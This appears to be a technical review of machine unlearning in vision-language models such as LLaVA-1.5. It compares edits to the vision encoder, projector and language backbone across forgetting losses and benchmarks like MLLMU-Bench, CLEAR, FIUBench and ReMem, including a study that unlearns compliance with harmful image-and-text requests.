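# Choosing which components of a vision-language model to unlearn in

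## The parts of a vision-language model and what unlearning asks of them

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes an image and some text as input and writes text as output. Many papers call the same thing a "multimodal large language model". Companies train these networks on very large collections of images and text, and a trained network can link a face to a name, a home town or an occupation. Machine unlearning is the attempt to change a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had never been in its training set, while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged.

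The usual motive for unlearning is privacy. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to request deletion of their personal data, but Ko, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Identity Lives* that deleting a database record does not change a model that has already learned from it. Retraining the model without the data would work, but Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) call this "computationally prohibitive" in *Protecting Privacy in Multimodal Large Language Models with MLLMU-Bench*. Unlearning edits the existing weights instead. A vision-language model has three parts with different jobs, so the first decision is which part to edit.

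### One question, followed through LLaVA-1.5

An example from Ko and colleagues pairs a photograph of a face with the question "Where does this person live?" The model is LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that much of the research in this field uses.

The photograph goes first to the vision encoder, the network that turns an image into a sequence of feature vectors. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. It cuts a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each square.

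Next comes the projector, which some papers call the connector. It is a small network that maps each feature vector into the input space of the language model. Garg, Saratchandran and Lucey (2025), in *SineProject*, write it as

F(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

where x is one feature vector, W₁ is a matrix of 4096 × 1024 weights, W₂ is a matrix of 4096 × 4096, b₁ and b₂ are vectors of constants, and φ is a fixed nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. The output has 4,096 numbers, exactly the length of the vectors that stand for words inside the language model. A patch of the photograph can therefore take a place in the input as if it were a word.

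The language backbone, here a chat model called Vicuna, takes the 576 projected vectors and the question as input and generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The three parts differ greatly in size. The projector's two matrices hold 4,194,304 and 16,777,216 weights, and with the constants the total comes to about 21 million. The encoder has 24 layers of roughly 12.6 million weights each, or some 300 million, and the backbone has about 6.7 billion. The projector is thus about 0.3% of the model and the encoder about 4%. But size is a poor guide to importance here, because the projector is what Garg and colleagues call the "sole pathway" between vision and language. Everything the backbone receives about a picture passes through it.

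A text-only question, such as "Where does Jane Doe live?", never passes through the encoder or the projector, so changing them cannot alter the answer, whether the aim is to keep that answer or to remove it.

Researchers commonly split answering a question about an image into two stages, identification, in which the model works out who is in the picture, and extraction, in which it recalls facts about that person. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2025) takes this account from three 2024 studies, by Cohen and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Yu and Ananiadou. It attributes identification mainly to the encoder and projector, and extraction mainly to the backbone. If so, damaging only identification would make the model fail on the photograph while leaving every fact about the person in the backbone.

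The two-stage account is only a useful first approximation, because later evidence blurs the boundary between the stages. Ko and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5-7B with the wrong face or the wrong name, then restored the correct internal signals one layer at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. For a name, the important layers were 0 to 5 of the backbone. For a face they were layers 7 to 12, after several layers in which the backbone had combined information across the image. Part of identification therefore seems to happen inside the language model. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026), which tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, likewise reports that no single pathway consistently controls access to an identity.

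### The forgetting losses and LoRA

An unlearning experiment needs a forget set, a retain set and a starting model. The forget set contains the examples whose influence should be removed, such as every question about 25 people. The retain set contains examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. The starting model, called "vanilla" in papers, is the model before unlearning.

In most experiments the starting model is an off-the-shelf model that has been fine-tuned (trained further on a small dataset) on profiles of invented people. Because the people are invented, the model cannot have learned the facts anywhere else, and researchers can train a comparison model that has never seen the forget set with little compute. But which parts of the model were trainable during this fine-tuning becomes a hidden variable. *MMUnlearner* (Huo, Yan and colleagues, 2025) left the encoder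 trainable at this stage so that it could learn the faces itself. An encoder that stays frozen holds nothing specific to the new people, so unlearning there can only break its recognition of faces it already knew.

Four losses recur in the literature. All of them use L, the loss that ordinary training minimizes, which is the average negative log-probability the model gives to each token of the correct answer.

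Gradient ascent (GA) does the reverse on the forget set. It minimises

−L(forget)

so the correct answers become less and less likely. The trouble is that this quantity has no floor. As the probability of an answer approaches zero its logarithm runs off to minus infinity, and the updates go on pushing long after the answer has gone, through weights that other abilities share.

Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the people to be kept:

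−L(forget) + L(retain)

The second term repairs some of the damage, but Huo and colleagues observe that the two terms pull the weights in conflicting directions and make the process unstable.

KL minimisation replaces the second term. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and it is zero when they agree. The loss is

−L(forget) + average over the retain set of KL(starting model ‖ current model)

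Gradient difference rewards correct answers about retained people, whereas KL minimisation rewards keeping the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer before unlearning, even where it was wrong.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) changes the forgetting term itself. Let p be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer and p_ref the probability under a fixed reference model. The loss is

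(2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p/p_ref)^β)

where β is a positive constant. Its virtue shows in the gradient. Differentiation gives the same direction as gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of 2r^β/(1 + r^β), with r = p/p_ref. When the current model and the reference agree, r is 1 and the weight is 1, which is plain gradient ascent. With β = 0.9, the value that Liu and colleagues use, an answer at a hundredth of its reference probability gets a weight of about 0.03. The push fades as the forgetting succeeds. As β shrinks towards zero the weight returns to 1 everywhere and the brake disappears.

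Papers use different reference models for NPO. Ko and colleagues use the starting model. Liu and colleagues use a model fine-tuned on the retain set alone, which is an odd choice because unlearning is supposed to make training such a model unnecessary. With that reference, r starts well above 1, so the early push is up to twice that of gradient ascent, and it weakens only as the model gets close to knowing nothing about the forgotten people. Results labeled "NPO" therefore don't always come from the same method.

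None of these losses settles which weights will move. Researchers often make that choice through LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. A frozen matrix W becomes

W + (α/r) B A

where B is tall and thin, A is short and wide, the rank r (a different r from the ratio above) is the width they share, and α is a scaling constant. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 8, A and B together have 65,536 weights against 16.8 million in W, or 0.4%. Rank 8 with α = 32 is the setting of Dontsov, Korzh and colleagues (2024) in *CLEAR*, while Garg and colleagues use rank 32. An experimenter who attaches these additions only to certain layers confines the unlearning to those layers, and "unlearning in the language backbone" often means precisely this. LoRA does not by itself protect anything else. A rank-8 update responds to only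 eight directions of input, but nothing stops those eight from being directions that ordinary photographs use heavily.

### Two different goals

Suppose that the unlearned model no longer answers the question about the photograph. Should it still answer "Where does Jane Doe live?"

For Huo and colleagues the answer is yes. They define the task as removing the visual patterns tied to a person while the language backbone keeps its textual knowledge, and they set three conditions for a concept C:

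1. The model fails to recognise C in images: asked about C in a picture, it does not give the correct answer.
2. General visual perception survives: asked about something in the image unrelated to C, it still answers correctly.
3. Knowledge inside the language model survives: asked about C in text alone, it still answers correctly.

Ideally, the model behaves as if its visual training had never included the relevant images. Huo and colleagues pursue this by updating only the weights that matter more to the forget set than to what should remain, in any of the three parts. Wang and colleagues have the same goal but change only the encoder and projector, which automatically satisfies the third condition.

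Liu and colleagues instead target every piece of private information about a person, with or without a picture, and Dontsov and colleagues also want both the face and the biography removed. This is surely the more natural reading of a deletion request under privacy law. A model that cannot recognize a person's face but still gives their address when prompted with their name has not deleted the address. The first condition above can hold even when only the link from picture to stored facts is broken. The narrower goal is still useful, for instance to stop a model from identifying strangers in snapshots when the facts about them are public anyway. Wang and colleagues add that the two goals can be pursued in sequence, by cutting the visual link first and then applying text unlearning to the backbone.

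The two goals differ on whether accuracy on text-only questions about the forgotten people should fall. In the experiments of Huo and colleagues, gradient ascent on LLaVA-1.5-7B lowered accuracy on image questions about those people from 45.8% to 43.2%, and on text-only questions from 38.4% to 32.5%. Huo and colleagues mark the text-only drop as a loss in their table, whereas Liu and colleagues would count it as a gain. Both goals are still evaluated with the same five measurements.

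| Measurement | Cutting the link from picture to person | Removing the facts altogether |
|---|---|---|
| Image questions about forgotten people | Falls to the level of guessing | Falls to the level of guessing |
| Text-only questions about forgotten people | Stays | Falls to the level of guessing |
| Questions about retained people | Stays | Stays |
| General visual ability | Stays | Stays |
| Ordinary content of the forgotten images | Stays | Stays |

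Many papers report only some of these rows, and the gap between the first two can be large. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods on real-world knowledge in LLaVA-1.5-7B. One of them, RMU, scrambles the model's internal activations on forget-set inputs. It cut accuracy on image questions from 74.9% to 4.5%, but text-only accuracy only from 79.9% to 74.1%. Reporting only the image result would make it look as though the model had lost the knowledge.

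Preserving knowledge of retained people and preserving general visual ability are also separate objectives, and *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists them separately. Retained people resemble the forgotten ones and usually come from the same dataset, so they test whether the method can distinguish between similar people. For general ability, Lin and colleagues use four public benchmarks unrelated to the forgotten identities, including OCRBench, which tests reading text in images. A method can preserve performance on the retain set, which it trains on, and still damage skills that no retain example uses.

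Papers omit the last row most often. A portrait of a forgotten person still shows hair, clothes and a background, and a good method should leave the model able to describe them. Ko and colleagues asked both kinds of question about the same image, "Where does this person live?" and "What color is this person's hair?". *Towards Benign Memory Forgetting for Selective Multimodal Large Language Model Unlearning* (2025) introduced S-MLLMUn Bench, a benchmark that builds this pairing into its 1,000 synthetic profiles. Without the pairing, a model that could no longer interpret certain images at all would look like a perfect success on the first row.

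### Reading scores on MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR

Most of the evidence comes from two collections of invented people. One is MLLMU-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, which has 500 fictitious profiles and 153 of real celebrities, each with seven image questions and seven text-only ones. Its forget sets contain 5%, 10% or 15% of the fictitious people. A test set shows the forgotten people in altered poses and rewords the questions, and the celebrity questions are used to check whether the model keeps knowledge it already had. According to *AIM* (2026), a paper on a later unlearning method, the multiple-choice questions on images have four options, so blind guessing scores 25%.

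CLEAR, by Dontsov and colleagues, adds faces to the 200 fictional authors in an older text-only benchmark. It has 3,770 captioned images and 4,000 text questions, and tests models on forgetting 2, 10 or 20 authors. Its main score combines three measures of how closely the model's output fits the true answers, so random guessing has no fixed score. The reference score comes instead from a "gold" model trained without the forgotten authors, which scores 0.19 on the forget set, compared with 0.35 for the model before unlearning.

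Zero is therefore the wrong target on either benchmark. Liu and colleagues describe the ideal result as behaviour indistinguishable from random guessing, and a multiple-choice score far below 25% suggests that the model still recognises the right option and avoids it. On CLEAR, a zero usually means that the model has collapsed. Gradient ascent, gradient difference, KL minimisation and RMU all scored 0.00 on both the forget set and the retain set.

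Unlearning has limited room to lower scores on MLLMU-Bench, because guessing alone gets 25% of the multiple-choice questions right. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with 5% of people to forget, the starting LLaVA model answered 51.7% of the questions about them correctly, 26.7 points above guessing. Gradient ascent lowered this to 44.4%, a little over a quarter of the way to chance. It also lowered accuracy on retained people from 46.1% to 39.1%. The forgetting was hardly selective, since accuracy fell 7.3 points on the people to forget and 7.0 points on the people to retain.

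MLLMU-Bench scores are also noisy. The benchmark's totals imply five multiple-choice image questions per person, or 125 for the 25 people in the smallest forget set. A score near 45% on 125 questions has a standard error of more than four points, so a two-point lead of one method over another means little on its own. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) excludes the benchmark. In its tests, the starting model answered only 18.9% of the forget questions correctly (apparently not a four-way choice), and a retrained model 6.2%. This left a range of only 12.7 points, and the differences between methods were no larger than the sampling error.

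CLEAR has a different weakness. An appendix to *MMUnlearner* reports that minor changes to training settings caused complete collapse, and attributes this to inconsistent pictures of the same invented person. *Cross-Modal Unlearning via Influential Neuron Path Editing in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) also found CLEAR unstable, and both papers use MLLMU-Bench for their detailed analyses.

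Chew and colleagues raise three objections that apply to both benchmarks. One is that researchers often score a method on the same examples it trained on, which hides overfitting. The difference between scores on training and fresh examples is substantially larger for image questions than for text-only ones, which makes sense because the same face or landmark can appear from any angle and in any light.

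They also object to invented facts because these may be too easy to remove. When Chew and colleagues applied NPO to two models, knowledge of facts from recent fine-tuning dropped sharply within the first epoch (one pass through the data), while knowledge from the original training decayed much more slowly. Their theoretical argument is that a model can always lose fine-tuned facts without losing older knowledge by returning to its weights from before fine-tuning. No such earlier copy exists for knowledge from pre-training, and under their assumptions a model can't successfully forget any of it without losing some other knowledge.

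The remaining objection is that most benchmarks run every method at the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. At a rate of 0.00001, Chew and colleagues found RMU clearly ahead of KL minimisation, which seemed to do nothing. At 0.00005, KL minimisation was ahead by a wide margin. Comparisons between components should be read with similar caution, since a learning rate that suits a backbone of 6.7 billion weights may not suit a projector of 21 million.

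## The same unlearning method applied to each component in turn

The most direct way to choose a component is to keep the forgetting loss and the data fixed, train one part of the model at a time, and compare the results. Studies that do this disagree about which component works best. Training only the projector gives the cleanest forgetting in one experiment but leaves most of the unwanted behaviour in place in another. Training only the vision encoder substantially reduces LLaVA-1.5-7B's general visual ability in one study and barely affects it in another. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the model acquired the knowledge to be removed.

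### Planted facts about invented people

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran an early comparison of this kind in *Benchmarking Vision Language Model Unlearning via Fictitious Facial Identity Dataset*. Their benchmark, FIUBench, pairs 400 synthetic faces with invented names, addresses, health records and criminal histories, and asks 20 questions about each face, always with the picture. They taught these facts to LLaVA-Phi-mini-3B, a relative of LLaVA with about 3 billion weights. They then used gradient difference to remove 5% of the faces (20 people, 400 questions) and varied only which components were trainable.

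| Parts trained during unlearning | Utility (higher is better) | Trace of forgotten answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and projector | 58.1 | 16.5 |
| Projector | 61.0 | 12.6 |
| Backbone | 64.8 | 18.8 |
| Projector and backbone | 61.6 | 13.0 |
| Projector and backbone, using generated descriptions | 73.5 | 50.1 |

Utility is the average of four scores, three on retained people and one on two public tests of general image understanding. The last column comes from a membership inference attack, which tests whether given data belonged to the training set. The attack uses the least probable tokens in an answer, because a model that has memorised the answer gives none of them a very low probability. A model never trained on the forgotten people scores 12.3 on this test and 88.6 on utility. The bottom row is a different method, which replaces the original questions and answers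 with descriptions that GPT-4o wrote about each person. This method caused little forgetting and has no bearing on the choice of component.

Ma and colleagues concluded that training the backbone alone keeps utility but does not forget enough, that training the encoder and projector together forgets but hurts performance on general images, and that training the projector, alone or with the backbone, gives a better balance. They adopted projector plus backbone as their default. Their results support only part of this. Adding the encoder to the projector did make both scores worse, but the case against training the backbone alone is weaker. It left a trace of 18.8, which is 6.5 points above the reference, whereas in the same paper KL minimisation left 42.1 and training the model to refuse left 64.2. Ma and colleagues also found that with gradient difference, more training steps bring more forgetting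 and less utility. They report each choice of components at only one stopping point, so the backbone run may have stopped at an earlier point in this progression. Every choice left utility 24 to 30 points below that of the model that never saw the forgotten people, while the choices differed from one another by less than seven points.

FIUBench also has no text-only questions, so a broken link from the picture and a deleted address look the same in its scores.

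The comparison in *MMUnlearner* includes text-only questions and a test of the encoder by itself, both of which Ma and colleagues left out. It applies the paper's own selective method to LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Parts trained | Forgotten people, image | Forgotten people, text | Retained people, image | Retained people, text | Celebrities, image | Celebrities, text |
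|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 37.5 | 47.4 | 54.9 |
| Projector and backbone | 30.4 | 33.4 | 43.2 | 36.9 | 46.5 | 53.9 |
| Encoder | 33.6 | 33.0 | 42.4 | 37.5 | 38.3 | 51.1 |
| All three | 31.2 | 34.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 46.7 | 54.9 |

The three choices are indistinguishable on forgetting. Their scores of 30.4%, 31.2% and 33.6% on the 125 image questions about the forgotten people correspond to 38, 39 and 42 correct answers. In the encoder-only run, the score on pictures of celebrities fell by nine points, which is far too much to be noise because that test has several hundred questions.

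Huo and colleagues attribute this loss to how their method protects the encoder. The method chooses which weights to spare using a set of examples to preserve, and that set contains no real-world photographs. Text-only questions also send no gradient to the encoder, so only the portraits of retained people could protect it. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the run that trained all three parts updated the encoder under the same rule and kept 46.7% on celebrities. Possibly most of the forgetting happens in the backbone when it is trained too, so the encoder changes less.

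In the encoder-only row, text-only accuracy fell by 5.4 points for forgotten people and by 3.8 for celebrities. These drops are unexpected because text-only questions never reach the encoder. Either the evaluation attached an image to the text questions, or weights outside the encoder also changed. The second explanation is possible because the published loss restricts only the forgetting term, not the ordinary training on retained people. The row may therefore not be a clean test of the encoder.

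Wang and colleagues cite this comparison as evidence that tuning the whole visual module (encoder and projector) works less well than tuning the whole model, but the row covers only the encoder. In the runs above, only Ma and colleagues trained the encoder and projector together, and they did not compare that with training the whole model.

### Harmful answers that nobody planted

Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, took three public models as they were, without using invented people, and tried to remove their tendency to answer harmful requests. The forget set held 1,500 attacks that combine an image with text. The loss combined gradient ascent on the harmful answer, ordinary training towards a fixed refusal, and a KL term that keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour on everyday picture questions. They added rank-32 LoRA adapters to the vision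 encoder, the "fusion" part that connects vision to language, the language model, or the last two together, and trained for 1,000 steps in each run.

The fusion part is the small projector in LLaVA-1.5-7B and the Q-Former, a transformer that compresses any image into 32 vectors, in InstructBLIP-7B. In IDEFICS-9B, it is a set of extra layers, placed at intervals throughout the backbone, that attend to the image. The table gives the percentage of replies that contain no refusal phrase, first for harmful requests with an image, then for 72 harmful requests in text alone.

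| Parts trained | LLaVA, image / text | InstructBLIP, image / text | IDEFICS, image / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 / 73.6 | 90.1 / 95.2 | 76.5 / 100 |
| Vision encoder | 59.9 / 73.6 | 26.9 / 96.1 | 50.8 / 100 |
| Fusion | 41.3 / 73.6 | 83.3 / 100 | 3.5 / 100 |
| Backbone | 0.3 / 44.4 | 0.4 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 4.2 |
| Fusion and backbone | 0.1 / 26.4 | 88.5 / 91.7 | 0.0 / 36.1 |

Training the backbone alone almost eliminated compliance with image attacks in all three models, and no other single part did so consistently. Balaji and colleagues conclude that additions to the backbone are both necessary and sufficient for the effect to carry over to text. "Necessary" is true by construction for LLaVA, because its encoder and projector never process text-only requests, so training either one left the text score at exactly 73.6%. "Sufficient" is generous, because LLaVA still did not refuse 44.4%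 of text requests after its backbone was trained. That count includes some harmless replies, such as repetitive nonsense and evasions that lack a standard refusal phrase. LlamaGuard, an automated safety classifier, flagged 16.7% as unsafe, but human raters found that it missed about half of the unsafe replies.

The combined runs are harder to interpret. Balaji and colleagues describe the results for InstructBLIP as identical whether or not the fusion part is trained with the backbone, but their detailed results show 0.4% for the backbone alone and 88.5% for both. For IDEFICS, they infer that changing the fusion layers interferes with the transfer to text, because the text score was 4.2% when only the backbone was trained and 36.1% when the fusion layers were trained too. But another backbone-only experiment in the same paper, with the same data, ended at 31.9%. The two backbone-only results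 differ by nearly as much as the two scores behind that inference.

They also propose that a fusion part needs enough capacity to carry the unlearning signal. As evidence, they measured how far the LoRA additions in the fusion part moved when only that part was trained. The movement was 13 for LLaVA, 60 for InstructBLIP and 162 for IDEFICS, against 275 to 356 for a backbone. IDEFICS had the most movement and the largest drop in compliance, 95%. The other two models don't fit the explanation, because InstructBLIP's fusion part moved more than four times as far as LLaVA's projector, but its compliance fell 7% against LLaVA's 36%. They used one learning rate for every component, which may also have skewed the comparison.

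In LLaVA, general visual ability was about the same whichever component was unlearned. Accuracy on VQA-v2, a public set of questions about everyday photographs, was 75.9% before unlearning and between 75.1% and 75.3% after every run. This is an easy test because the examples that the KL term protects came from the same dataset, and it cannot rule out the kind of damage that *MMUnlearner* found on celebrities. The vision encoder run also unlearned little in LLaVA, so little damage was likely.

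The result fits how the models were built. LLaVA's backbone is a chat model that had learned from text, including how to do harmful things, before an encoder was attached. The projector had no comparable knowledge to remove. An earlier paper, *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* (2024), found that unlearning on text, applied only to the language model, carried over to harmful requests with images.

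In such comparisons, a forget set from elsewhere may target knowledge the model never had. *On the Role of Vision and Language in Harmful Response Generation*, a component-wise study of LLaVA-1.5-7B, avoids this by drawing the forget set from the model itself. Given a text prompt and a blank placeholder image, the model first lists short phrases for a harmful category. It then expands each phrase into four scene descriptions, an image generator draws the scenes, and LLaVA answers both neutral and harmful questions about each picture. The neutral answers serve as examples to retain, so each image contributes to both the forget and retain terms of the loss. If the model can name the harmful concepts when given a blank image, its knowledge of them does not depend on vision and is probably stored in the backbone.

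### What the starting model could learn with

Fine-tuning can store a planted fact only in the weights it updates. If the encoder is frozen during fine-tuning, a comparison model that learns only the retained people has exactly the same encoder as the starting model, so any unlearning step that changes the encoder moves it away from that ideal result.

The published setups differ on this point, and several leave it open.

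| Study | How the starting model got the knowledge | Parts that could change at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues (FIUBench) | Fine-tuning on all 400 faces, 10 epochs | Projector and backbone by default, but not specified for this stage |
| *MMUnlearner* (MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR) | LoRA, 4 epochs | Encoder, projector and backbone |
| Kwon and colleagues (ReMem, described below) | LoRA at rank 64, 5 epochs | Not specified |
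| *AIM* (MLLMU-Bench and ReMem) | A released MLLMU-Bench model; a LoRA adapter for ReMem | Not specified |
| Balaji and colleagues | The original training of three public models | All knowledge predates the experiment |

Huo and colleagues took their training settings from the official scripts of MLLMU-Bench and CLEAR. *AIM*, whose method changes only the encoder, starts from a different model, which is a publicly shared MLLMU-Bench model according to the release page for its weights, *LLaVA-1.5-7B unlearning checkpoints*. Two papers that both report "LLaVA-1.5-7B on MLLMU-Bench" can therefore start from different weights. The starting scores suggest that this happens, since the model of Liu and colleagues correctly answered 51.7% of the image questions about the people to forget and that of Huo and colleagues 45.8%.

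This explains some of the conflicting results. If the projector and backbone learned the FIUBench faces, as the default suggests, then training the encoder too during unlearning could only add damage, and it did make both scores worse. In the harmful-answer experiments, the knowledge predates any training on images, and unlearning the backbone works best by a wide margin. *MMUnlearner* is harder to explain, because its encoder was free to learn the faces, yet training only the projector and backbone removed just as much. The encoder may not have learned the faces even though it could, and Huo and colleagues do not report how much each component changed while the model was learning them. A study would separate the two effects if it taught the same facts once with a frozen encoder and once with a trainable one, then unlearned each component in both models.

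The teaching stage also affects how activations are arranged inside the model, which some methods rely on. *AIM* compares the backbone's last-layer activations for questions about identity ("What is this person's profession?") with those for questions about appearance ("Is the person wearing glasses?"). The two kinds occupy separate regions, and identity questions cluster by person while appearance questions cluster by question type. An appendix attributes the separation to fine-tuning, since the pre-trained model does not show it. A method that uses this separation therefore relies on a structure the experimenter created, and knowledge from pre-training may not be arranged the same way.

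### Whether the model learned the facts at all

Comparing components also requires a starting model that has learned the information to be removed. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, argue that on two common benchmarks it mostly has not. They fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B separately on FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench, showed each model pictures of 20 people from its training data, and measured the probability of the correct name after the words "The name of the person in the image is". The geometric mean of the per-token probabilities was 4.25% for FIUBench and 9.76% for MLLMU-Bench. For the least probable tokens in the name, the probability was 0.05% and 0.41%. The unmodified model scored far higher on both measures for real public figures. The fine-tuned models also did badly at reproducing exact details such as names and jobs.

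Ma and colleagues had reported that models did learn in the teaching stage on their own benchmark, FIUBench. After that stage, LLaVA-Phi-mini-3B's answers rose from 0.07 to 85.8 out of 100 in a grading by GPT-4o mini, and Llama-3.2-Vision-11B's from 0.09 to 82.1. Their unlearning results also imply real learning, because after KL minimisation the smaller model still produced 41.2% of the keywords from the answers it was meant to forget, against 13.3% for a model that had never seen them. Different models and training recipes probably explain much of the conflict with Kwon and colleagues' result, but the probe matters too. FIUBench's training data gives the name as a bare answer ("Gina Silva."), so a model could have learned the pair and still give the name a low probability after a sentence opening it never practised. Kwon and colleagues show that the teaching stage can fail, which is a good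 reason to check it every time, but they don't show that it failed in every earlier study.

They trace the failure to too little repetition and to the form of the questions. In a test on a single invented person, they varied the number of question-answer pairs from 20 to 200. Recall improved with the number of pairs, while perplexity (a measure of how unlikely the model finds the right answer) fell until 160 pairs and jumped at 180, which they read as overfitting. As for form, "What is the address of the person in this image?" combines identification with recall, and existing benchmarks train models almost entirely on questions like this. Adding questions that supply the name ("Given that this is Anika Sharma-Nguyen, what is their address?") improved results on both kinds, and a share of 70% worked best. The mix may also affect where the model stores the facts. A model trained only on questions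 about "the person in this image" has no need to link the facts to a name, so it may be unable to retrieve them when asked a text-only question.

Their benchmark, ReMem, applies these lessons to 20 invented people, each with 100 question-answer pairs in the 70:30 mix and 100 pictures in varied poses, clothes and settings. A held-out test uses new question templates and image layouts. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B reproduced 91.5% of the key details exactly, and 81.3% on the held-out test. The 13B version reached 96.4% and 88.0%. Before fine-tuning, the models already scored 11% to 13%, presumably because some attributes, such as gender, are visible in a portrait. Complete forgetting on ReMem should therefore return scores to about that level.

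When facts are this well learned, unlearning can have a much larger effect, but it can also do much more damage. Kwon and colleagues used five standard losses to remove four of the 20 people from the 7B model, without comparing components. NPO reduced exact recall of the forgotten details to 21.8% on questions that give the name, but it also reduced recall for the retained people to 50.5%. With gradient difference, recall was 28.6% for the forgotten people and 74.6% for the retained ones. Both losses substantially reduced recall for the people the model was supposed to remember. On MMBench, a test of general image understanding, the model's score fell from 71.3% to 68.7% with NPO and to 70.7% with gradient difference.

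ReMem adds a measure called Exposure, which asks how highly the model ranks the true answer among all the values that the attribute takes in the dataset:

Exposure = 100 × (n − rank) / (n − 1)

where n is the number of candidate values and rank 1 is the most probable. Kwon and colleagues take NPO's Exposure of about 52 as a warning that the knowledge is only masked. The formula does not support that reading. If the model ranked the candidates at random, the average rank would be (n + 1)/2 and the average Exposure exactly 50, so a score of 52 is close to what a model with no knowledge of the person would get. On the same scale, a loss that trains the 13B model to prefer refusals left Exposure at 63 to 66, and there the suspicion of masking is better founded.

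## Unlearning in the vision encoder

A model can learn to avoid an answer without losing the knowledge behind it. In *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026) expect this result whenever unlearning changes the language backbone. The model stops writing "Alex Ferguson" when asked who is in the photograph, but it still answers yes to "Is the person in the image Alex Ferguson?" They therefore train the vision encoder and freeze the backbone.

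Wang and colleagues arrive at nearly the same design from the two-stage account of identification and extraction. Breaking recognition prevents the model from looking up the facts but leaves its text-only answers unchanged. Freezing the backbone also cut the time per epoch by more than half in their runs.

The case for unlearning in the encoder doesn't strictly depend on the two-stage account. The backbone receives images through the encoder, so damaging the encoder's output can break recognition even if the backbone stores the identity. Ko and colleagues hold that the early and middle layers of the backbone do store it, and that editing them hardly disturbs visual processing. Successful forgetting in the encoder would show only that recognition depends on the encoder's output, which is consistent with their view.

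### Supervising the encoder from the far end

A forgetting loss scores the words that come out of the model. To change an encoder weight θ, training has to carry that score backwards through the whole backbone:

∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂y) (∂y/∂v) (∂v/∂θ)

Here y is the backbone's output and v is the projected image vectors. The middle factor covers every layer of the frozen language model. Wang and colleagues argue that the signal is very weak after crossing those layers, so a loss on the final answer suits training the whole model but not the encoder and projector alone. Their three-step solution, Visual Knowledge Distillation, adds a loss directly on v.

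1. Pruning. For each neuron, the method divides its average activation on image questions about the forgotten people by its activation on the data to be kept. It switches off neurons whose ratio exceeds a threshold.
2. Masking. As in *MMUnlearner*, the forgetting term may change only the weights that matter most to the forgotten faces, here judged by a ratio of squared gradients.
3. Fine-tuning. The remaining training minimises the loss below.

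L = −α L_image(forget) + L_text(forget) + L_image(retain) + L_text(retain) + β ‖f − t‖²

The first four terms are ordinary losses on answers, the first with its sign reversed and the mask applied. In the last term, f is the projector's output for a retained image in the model under training, and t is the output for the same image in the starting model, the "teacher". Wang and colleagues used α = 1.25 and β = 0.3. They prune and mask only the encoder's MLP layers (the blocks that process each vector separately), mainly the deeper ones, because earlier research found that shallow layers respond to textures and deep ones to objects.

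The teacher supervises only the images to be kept. Forgetting still comes from the loss on the final answer, which Wang and colleagues write is sufficient to erase the target. The two text terms have no effect if the backbone is really frozen, because text-only questions produce no gradient in the visual module.

Their ablation on LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU-Bench separates the ingredients. All scores are percentages of correct answers.

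| Parts trained and method | Forgotten people, image | Forgotten people, text | Retained people, image | Celebrities, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.8 | 38.4 | 45.2 | 47.4 |
| Whole model, answer loss only | 40.0 | 33.6 | 44.3 | 46.6 |
| Visual module, answer loss only | 15.8 | 24.0 | 20.5 | 19.8 |
| Visual module, with mask | 33.2 | 33.4 | 39.1 | 40.5 |
| Visual module, with distillation | 30.8 | 30.6 | 40.7 | 44.8 |
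| Whole model, mask and distillation | 35.6 | 31.8 | 42.1 | 45.9 |
| Visual module, mask and distillation | 29.8 | 35.8 | 45.0 | 46.9 |

The third row suggests that the signal was strong enough to wreck the encoder but imprecise. With the backbone frozen and only a loss on answers, accuracy fell below the 25% expected from guessing, and it fell almost as far for retained people and celebrities. Distillation alone brought the score on celebrities back from 19.8% to 44.8%. A loss on a retained answer constrains the image vectors only through the few words they lead to, whereas the distillation term compares all 576 vectors of 4,096 numbers, about 2.4 million values per picture. This difference is a likelier reason that distillation worked than the length of the path.

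The last two rows give the fairest comparison with full fine-tuning because they share the same loss and mask. Training only the visual module reduced accuracy on the people to be forgotten to 29.8%, against 35.6% for full fine-tuning, a difference of about seven of the 125 questions. It also preserved more knowledge of the retained people. This modest advantage for freezing the backbone contrasts with the encoder-only result in *MMUnlearner*, where accuracy on celebrities fell nine points. The lead in forgetting over *MMUnlearner*'s best method is only 1.4 points, less than two questions. The gain in retention is clearer on Qwen2-VL-7B, where accuracy on pictures of retained people stayed at the starting model's 56.0%, compared with 52.6% for *MMUnlearner*'s method.

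The text-only column has the same anomaly as the encoder-only run in *MMUnlearner*. Text-only scores should not change when the backbone is frozen, yet accuracy on forgotten people dropped from 38.4% to as little as 24.0%. Wang and colleagues use this column to argue that the mask protects textual knowledge, but it cannot support that inference until someone explains why the scores change.

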